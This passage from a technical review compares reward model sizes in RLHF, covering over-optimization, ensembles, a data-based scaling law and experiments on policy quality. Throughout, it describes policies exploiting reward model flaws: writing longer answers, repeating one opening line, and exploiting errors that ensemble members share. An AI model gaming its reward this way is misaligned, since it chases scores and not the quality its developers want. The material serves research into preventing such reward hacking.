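With Raychev and colleagues' 4B reasoning judge, however, the gold ratings of the two larger policies peaked early and then declined. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps. With a 4B judge that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher ratings and showed no such early decline.

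These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because training steps and KL divergence measure different things. The 8B policy may have moved further from its starting point in 130 steps than the smaller ones did in 400. The training algorithm was also different, and each curve comes from a single run. But the best number of training steps may still depend on the size of the policy.

### Testing a reward model against its twin

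A gold model is an artificial substitute for human judgment. Bai and colleagues came closer to real preferences by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored the policies' answers with the second. If a policy exploits flaws that only the first model has, the first model's score keeps rising while the second model's score lags.

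With 52B reward models, the two scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, and then diverged. In another set of runs, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, and those trained against small reward models eventually got poor scores from a 52B one. Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust.

Part of their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Larger versions of the second model gave more clearly different scores to good and bad policies, which is useful but doesn't show that they are harder to exploit. In the runs with matched sizes, smaller reward models were paired with smaller policies, so these runs don't isolate the effect of reward model size. 52B models had also written almost all the training answers, so the smaller policies wrote text that was unfamiliar to every reward model, and some of their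 runs became unstable.

The method also can't detect flaws the two reward models share. Both started from the same kind of pretrained model and were trained on data from the same group of crowdworkers, so they could overrate the same bad answers. Both scores would then rise together, and the policy would look better than it was.

### A limit set by the amount of data

Gao and colleagues could describe how over-optimization changes with reward model size more cleanly than how it changes with the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a law for the latter in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

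√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The theory treats optimization as picking a good answer from many whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When N is large, the best of N answers exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). Picking the best of N produces a KL divergence K of about log N, so the gain is about σ√(2K). This matches the 2022 finding that quality at first rises roughly in proportion to √K.

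The data impose a second limit because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons provide information about roughly 2pM answers that the policy could use. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

If there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.001, log(1 + 2pM) is about 6.4, so a KL divergence above 6.4 cannot raise this limit, which is about 3.6σ. Doubling the data raises the limit by only about 5%.

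To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, then used each to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score across the different numbers of answers they tried.

With the 0.6B proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy alone don't determine the exact form. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better. With noisy labels, it explained about 95–96% of the variation for the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies.

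This revises the 2022 result by linking the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data. In the earlier formula, the peak depends on α and β, which researchers have to measure again for each reward model and dataset. The new theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Above that level, the data contains no further information for improving the policy, and training risks over-optimization. The 2022 formula is still needed to describe how fast quality falls past the peak, because the new law gives only the best gain that the data and the KL limit allow.

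The theory's upper limit has no term for reward model size, but the theory assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good. A pretrained language model already contains a great deal of information about good answers before it is trained on any comparisons, and a larger one usually contains more. A larger reward model could therefore help in a way the theory leaves out.

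Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed 4B model had already written, so the answers never changed in response to the proxy's flaws. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can develop kinds of answers that the starting model would almost never produce, and the law remains untested for such a policy.

### One large reward model or several small ones

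For the memory of one frozen 175B reward model, a developer could run 29 reward models with 6B parameters each and combine their scores. Such an ensemble would avoid the unstable training that OpenAI reported at 175B, and it averages out errors that its members don't share. The earlier formula for the error variance of two averaged value functions becomes, for k reward models,

σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ).

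With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, 29 reduce it to 52%, and no number can reduce it below 50%. A handful of small models therefore provides most of the benefit with a fraction of the compute.

Besides averaging the scores, Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried using the lowest score and subtracting a penalty from the average when the members disagree. Suppose three members score one answer 4, 1 and 1, and another answer 2, 2 and 2. The averages are equal, but the 4 may come from a flaw in one member. Both methods rank the second answer higher. In experiments based on the gold model design, they almost eliminated over-optimization with best-of-n sampling. With PPO they reduced it, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it.

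Neither method helps when every member makes the same mistake. If all three members give an overlong answer a 4, the lowest score is also 4 and there is no disagreement to penalize. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Even then, the members shared some errors, and policies learned to exploit them. Separate pretraining runs also take far more compute than fine-tuning one pretrained model several times.

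Asking one judge repeatedly takes fewer resources, but the errors in its answers overlap even more. Raychev and colleagues took the majority verdict from 5 or 16 responses by the same reasoning judge, and accuracy improved only modestly. During policy training, they used a single response for each ordering of the two stories to avoid the extra computation.

Whether an ensemble or a larger model is better depends on where the errors come from. An ensemble helps with errors that vary between training runs, such as those caused by the random seed or data order. A larger model can also correct errors that all small models share because they lack the necessary ability. If no 1.5B model can follow a proof, averaging the scores of many such models will not show whether the proof is correct, but a 72B model may be able to check it. If the labelers preferred longer answers regardless of quality, both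 the ensemble and the larger model will learn that preference, and only different comparisons can correct it.

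## Experiments that vary reward model size, and what developers use

Developers care more about the policy a reward model produces than about the reward model's accuracy. The most direct evidence on the effect of reward model size therefore comes from experiments that train the same starting policy against reward models of several sizes and compare the resulting policies on separate benchmarks.

### One policy and four reward models

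For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's researchers trained reward models with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters, all from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. They then used each one with GRPO to train the same policy, a 7B reasoning model called AceReason-Nemotron.

The main test was ArenaHard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult user requests. Such judges tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, so the researchers also calculated a style-controlled score that corrects for length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the best style-controlled score. It was also about 3% more accurate on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems than the policy trained with the 7B reward model, even though the training prompts contained no mathematics. On code, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

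With the 7B reward model, the policy scored much better on ArenaHard without style control than with it. Its answers kept getting longer during training as the reward rose, but their length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. The small reward model evidently gave higher rewards to longer answers, and the policy learned to write them. A developer who looked only at accuracy on fixed pairs would have seen little sign of this, because the 7B model scored 92.0% on RewardBench and the 72B model 95.2%.

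Training with the 7B reward model also tended to collapse early. The researchers tried three measures against this:

- A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.
- Averaging the loss within each answer first gives every answer equal weight. If the loss is instead averaged over all tokens in the batch, a 1,000-token answer counts ten times as much as a 100-token one.
- Reward shaping normalizes the scores for each prompt and then squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. An answer one standard deviation above the average gets 0.76, and one three standard deviations above gets 0.995, so an extreme score has limited influence.

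The table shows the best checkpoint before collapse in each run with the 7B reward model.

| Measures used | Training step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6% |
| KL penalty, averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2% |
| All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2% |

The measures extended the usable run from 350 to 950 steps, but the last 400 steps brought less improvement than that increase suggests. Reward shaping raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2 points, but the style-controlled score and the mathematics result both fell slightly. All three runs used the KL penalty, so the table doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

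In a separate test, the researchers trained an 8B policy with the 72B reward model. Without any of the three measures, the best checkpoint came at step 600, with a style-controlled score of 89.4 and 75.0% on AIME 2025. With all three, it came at step 500, with 89.1 and 73.8%. The measures were therefore unnecessary with the larger reward model. But this policy was much stronger from the start than the one in the 7B test, so reward model size may not explain all of the difference in stability.

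Besides using a large reward model, the researchers restricted the prompts. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, so the researchers took all their prompts from that data. They also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, for which rule-based checkers are more reliable than a reward model. In early experiments, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME 2025 result by 2%.

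### Why this does not refute the 2022 report

OpenAI's and Nvidia's findings on stability don't conflict, because they concern different training runs. OpenAI reported that training the 175B reward model was itself unstable and gave PPO's value function poor starting weights. Nvidia found that the large reward model was the stable one for training the policy, after the reward model was finished.

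Nvidia used GRPO, which has no value function to initialize, so erratic reward model outputs at earlier tokens could not have harmed its runs.

A value function also needs much more memory than a frozen reward model of the same size. By the earlier count, a frozen 72B reward model takes 144 GB. If Nvidia had used PPO with a value function copied from it, the copy would have needed another 1,152 GB, nine times what the 8B policy needs for training. That would have been hard to justify even if the value function had worked perfectly.

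At 72B, Nvidia's reward model was also less than half the size of OpenAI's 175B model, and its learning rate of 2e-6 was less than a quarter of the 9e-6 that OpenAI used at 6B. The Nvidia model's success is evidence that a 72B reward model can score answers reliably, but it does not explain what went wrong at 175B.

### Two reward models under PPO and GRPO

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) came closer to OpenAI's set-up in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using PPO to train a 9B policy from the GLM4 family with reward models of 9B and 32B parameters. They trained both reward models on the same mix of about 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code, with pairwise preferences for chat and correct-or-incorrect labels for reasoning problems.

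The researchers ran both PPO and GRPO, with 4 or 16 answers to each prompt. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks, two in mathematics and one each in science, code and general knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 50.7.

| Algorithm | Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
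| GRPO | 9B | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better in all four comparisons. Its advantage was 1.2 points with PPO and 1.6 with GRPO when the policy wrote four answers per prompt, but only about half that with 16 answers. More answers evidently made up for some of the small reward model's weakness.

Extra answers take much more computation than a larger reward model, though. With GRPO, a 9B policy, its reference model and a 9B reward model use about 108 billion operations per token. A 32B reward model raises this by 43%, to 154 billion, whereas writing 16 answers instead of 4 quadruples the total. The 32B reward model with 4 answers still beat the 9B one with 16. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the reward model, but a developer trains it once and can use it in many runs.

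The larger reward model did not visibly harm PPO. But Hou and colleagues don't state the size of the value function or how they initialized it. If it had 9B parameters throughout, the experiment changed only the scores and did not test OpenAI's concern.

Dropping the value function did not guarantee stability either, since GRPO was less stable than PPO until the researchers shrank all negative rewards by a constant factor. Even then, GRPO moved the policy further from its starting model and lengthened its answers more. The two algorithms' final scores were still similar, so the advantage of the larger reward model did not depend on the algorithm.

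### Where the smaller reward model did better

The result reversed on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of how well a model's answers suit its users. Hou and colleagues left out the mathematics and reasoning categories, and policies trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better on the rest than those trained with the 32B one. They suggest that a larger reward model may overfit the noise in human preferences.

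That explanation is a conjecture, though it fits the rest of their results, because mathematics and code have correct answers and their labels should be less noisy than preferences about chat. The researchers did not test it by comparing the two models' losses on unseen preferences. They also had only one reward model of each size, so chance differences between training runs could have produced the same reversal. Since each reward model learned both tasks at once, the larger one may also have learned to reward correctness at the expense of what AlignBench measures.

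The problem was milder for general knowledge. With 16 answers per prompt and the 32B reward model, PPO lowered the policy's score from 71.4 to 69.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects. GRPO left the score unchanged.

Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the policy. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. The gain also shrank with a 200B reward model, so the drop may have occurred because a strong policy has less left to learn from this kind of training. The result is therefore not clear evidence against using a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did when it paired a 6B reward model with a 175B policy.

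The 200B reward model was larger than the one OpenAI found unstable. Hou and colleagues mention no trouble training it, but they give no details of that run.

### What a 70B reward model added to a 13B policy

The largest difference in reward model size under PPO comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Their policy was Tülu 2, a 13B model built on Llama 2. They trained 13B and 70B reward models on either UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 comparisons labeled by a language model, or a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 comparisons.

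They tested each reward model in three ways. RewardBench measured its accuracy on fixed pairs. In a best-of-16 test, it picked one of 16 answers from the untrained policy. Finally, they used it to train the policy with PPO and averaged the policy's results on 11 benchmarks by category. Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.8 overall and solved 46% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
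|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, increasing the reward model from 13B to 70B nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 but raised the average score after PPO by only 0.6 points, mostly because of GSM8K. The larger reward model was better at recognizing good answers, but training with it improved the policy only slightly. Hou and colleagues also saw much larger gains from picking the best answer than from PPO.

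RewardBench scores predicted policy performance poorly. The reward model with the lowest score produced the second-best policy, and the one with the highest score produced the worst. Training the 13B reward model on the larger dataset raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points but slightly lowered the policy's average score.

The 70B model trained on the mixture also did worse on RewardBench than the 13B one. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy comparisons from StackExchange hurt the larger model because it had more capacity to fit them. So two groups have independently proposed that larger reward models fit more of the noise in their training data, but neither has tested the idea.

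A second policy, built on Llama 3 8B, had similar results. Its average score rose from 64.9 with an 8B reward model to 65.8 with a 70B one. Most of the gain came from reasoning, which rose from 57.0 to 60.8.

The larger reward model was more useful when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy trained with a 70B reward model solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before PPO. The 13B UltraFeedback model, by contrast, did worse on mathematical prompts than on the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on.

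Even a large reward model did not always protect against unfamiliar prompts. When Ivison and colleagues added more mathematics and code prompts to the Llama 3 run with the 70B reward model, the average score dropped from 65.8 to 58.9, below the policy's 61.3 before PPO. This result and Nvidia's collapses on unfamiliar prompts suggest that developers should check whether the prompts suit the reward model, whatever its size.

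The 70B reward model also worked well with a weaker KL penalty and was less sensitive to the penalty's exact strength. This agrees with Nvidia's finding that a 72B reward model needed no penalty, and with the earlier evidence that larger reward models slow over-optimization. Larger reward models therefore help partly by working across a wider range of settings, which comparing only the best scores doesn't show.

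Ivison and colleagues recommend a large reward model but add that a 13B one does almost as well when compute is limited. A reward model more than five times as large raised the average by only 0.6 points. The average varied much more with the choice of preference data. They trained the same 13B policy on 14 datasets with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and the average ranged from 51.5 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best.

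### Language models as judges

Developers can also use a generative judge, often without further training. Size seems to help here too, although the gains taper off.

In story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with judges from 0.6B to 14B. They used an online version of DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories, the judge picks one, and the update makes that one more likely relative to the other. Like GRPO, this method has no value function.

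Among judges that answered immediately, bigger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was much bigger than the policy. The 32B gold judge's ratings peaked at 1,488 for the policy trained with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained with the 14B judge would beat the one trained with the 4B judge in about 79% of comparisons. An 8B policy trained with a 4B judge peaked at 1,736, so doubling the policy's size helped about as much as more than tripling the judge's. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one.

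High ratings did not necessarily mean good writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge that answered immediately, 94% of the best-rated checkpoint's stories began with the same line. The gold judge compares stories in pairs and doesn't penalize such repetition across stories.

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7B policy to answer questions about images and used ordinary Qwen2.5 models to judge its open-ended answers. All nine reported measures improved when the judge grew from 7B to 14B, and again from 14B to 32B, though the second gain was smaller on eight of them. The paper attributes the improvement to larger judges' ability to distinguish subtly different answers.

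*DRT* (2026) rewards the quality of a model's reasoning about images. Training with any Qwen3 judge from 14B up gave results within 1 point of those from the 235B judge, and only the 8B judge fell further behind. The policy trained with the 235B judge wrote the shortest reasoning, which matters to a developer who pays for every token the finished policy writes.

A reward model smaller than the policy can hurt results even when it keeps learning during the policy's training. *rePIRL* (2026) trains a reward model that scores individual steps of a mathematical solution. For a 3B policy, replacing the 3B reward model with a 1.5B one lowered the results, although they still beat a baseline trained with the leave-one-out method.

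### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

Even if larger reward models are more accurate, they may not lead to better policies. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on a benchmark predicts policy quality only among low-scoring reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to similarly good 8B policies under PPO.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the PPO prompts differed from those in the reward model's training data. Even reward models with top scores then often failed to improve the policy. Switching to a larger reward model from another family could therefore hurt results more than the extra size helps. Different starting models don't always cause this problem. Nvidia successfully trained a policy built on Qwen3 with a reward model built on Qwen2.5, although it also took its prompts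 from the reward model's dataset.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, but the policy's update also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it uses only the scores of answers the policy writes.

Consider a policy that can give four answers to a prompt and has a separate logit for each. In the plain policy gradient, the average push on an answer's logit is

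probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose answer A is the best, followed by B, C and D. D is gibberish that the policy never writes.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score from model 1 | Push from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Push from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.98 | −0.002 | −0.8 | −0.35 |
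| C | 20% | −1 | 0.96 | −0.005 | 0.0 | −0.02 |
| D | 0% | −2 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while model 2 ranks only five correctly because it puts C above B. Yet the first update raises the true reward about 45 times as fast with model 2 as with model 1. Nearly all of model 1's score range separates gibberish from everything else, which is useless to a policy that never writes gibberish.

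Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. It is 0.0002 for model 1 and 0.65 for model 2. For language models in general, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that low variance both makes the gradient weak at the start and limits how fast it can grow. The limit on growth is needed because a gradient that starts weak could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

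They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong. The second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, as in the table. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small learning rates.

Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 50 would strengthen its training signal. But developers usually normalize scores over a broad collection of answers. If bad answers like D account for much of the spread in that collection, the gaps between A, B and C stay small after normalization.

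GRPO should reduce this problem because it rescales the scores for each prompt. In the example, it would turn model 1's scores for A, B and C into advantages of about 1.1, −0.3 and −1.6. This helps only if the small differences between the original scores are reliable. Razin and colleagues also consider their conclusions relevant to GRPO.

### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B policy with the leave-one-out method. A separate reward model served as the gold model. They trained five reward models from the same supervised model, varying how much of the training data came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing the ranking.

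The table shows three of the five, the compressed model and the gold model. All scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
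| Gold model, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold model.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. Its highest correlation, 0.94, was with the average of reward variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, which lowers the correlation with accuracy, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful.

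High reward variance makes the policy learn quickly, but accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, the gold reward leveled off sooner and could fall, because the policy began exploiting their errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach the same gold reward with less KL divergence.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four publicly available reward models of 2B to 8B parameters. The best reward model differed between policies. One 2B model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise accordingly. Size alone doesn't ensure accuracy, since the 8B model scored 74.5 on RewardBench and another 2B model scored 88.4.

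None of these experiments isolates the effect of reward model size on variance, and other evidence is mixed. Anthropic's larger reward models separated the scores of good and bad policies more clearly, whereas the 14B video model described earlier left smaller gaps between scores than the 8B one. Developers can easily measure the variance by sampling several answers to each prompt from the policy, scoring them with each candidate reward model, and comparing the spread on a common scale. One way to increase it is to train the reward model on some of the policy's own answers, as Razin and colleagues did.

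### The sizes developers have chosen

Published work covers a very wide range of ratios between reward model and policy. The table includes finished models and the larger experiments.

| Work | Year | Reward model | Policy | Reward model size ÷ policy size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 6B | 1.3B | 4.6 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 6B | 6B | 1 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 6B | 175B | 0.03 |
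| Anthropic's runs with matched sizes | 2022 | up to 52B | the same | 1 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 2024 | 70B | 13B | 5.4 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 2024 | 70B | 8B | 8.8 |
| Hou and colleagues | 2024 | 32B | 9B | 3.6 |
| Hou and colleagues | 2024 | 32B | 200B | 0.16 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | 72B | 14B | 5.1 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | 72B | 8B | 9.0 |
| *rePIRL* | 2026 | 3B | 3B | 1 |
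| *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* | 2026 | 72B | 7B | 10.3 |

Developers also gave different reasons for their choices. OpenAI wanted to save compute, avoid unstable training and use one reward model for every policy. Nvidia chose 72B because larger reward models generalized better to unfamiliar answers from the policy and relied less on style. Ivison and colleagues chose 70B because it gave the best average score. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* used a large judge because larger judges gave more accurate feedback on open-ended answers.

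A high ratio often results from a small policy. Every ratio above 1 in the table pairs a policy of at most 14B parameters with a reward model of at most 72B. For a 175B policy, a ratio of 9 would require a reward model with almost 1.6 trillion parameters. The results for small policies don't show that such a model would be worth building.

A large reward model adds a lot of memory and computation to a run, even when the policy is small. Nvidia's 8B policy needs 128 GB for training by the earlier count, and the frozen 72B reward model needs 144 GB. The reward model uses 144 billion operations per token, compared with 64 billion for the policy. The difference in total operations is smaller, because the reward model processes only the final answer and not the long reasoning before it. Nvidia used the same reward model for its 8B and 14B policies, so it had to train the 72B model only once.

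Availability probably also influenced these choices. The largest Llama 2 model had 70B parameters, and the largest Qwen2.5 model in Nvidia's comparison had 72B. Neither experiment could show whether a larger reward model from the same family would have done better. The table covers only developers who published both sizes, so the ratios may not be typical of commercial models.
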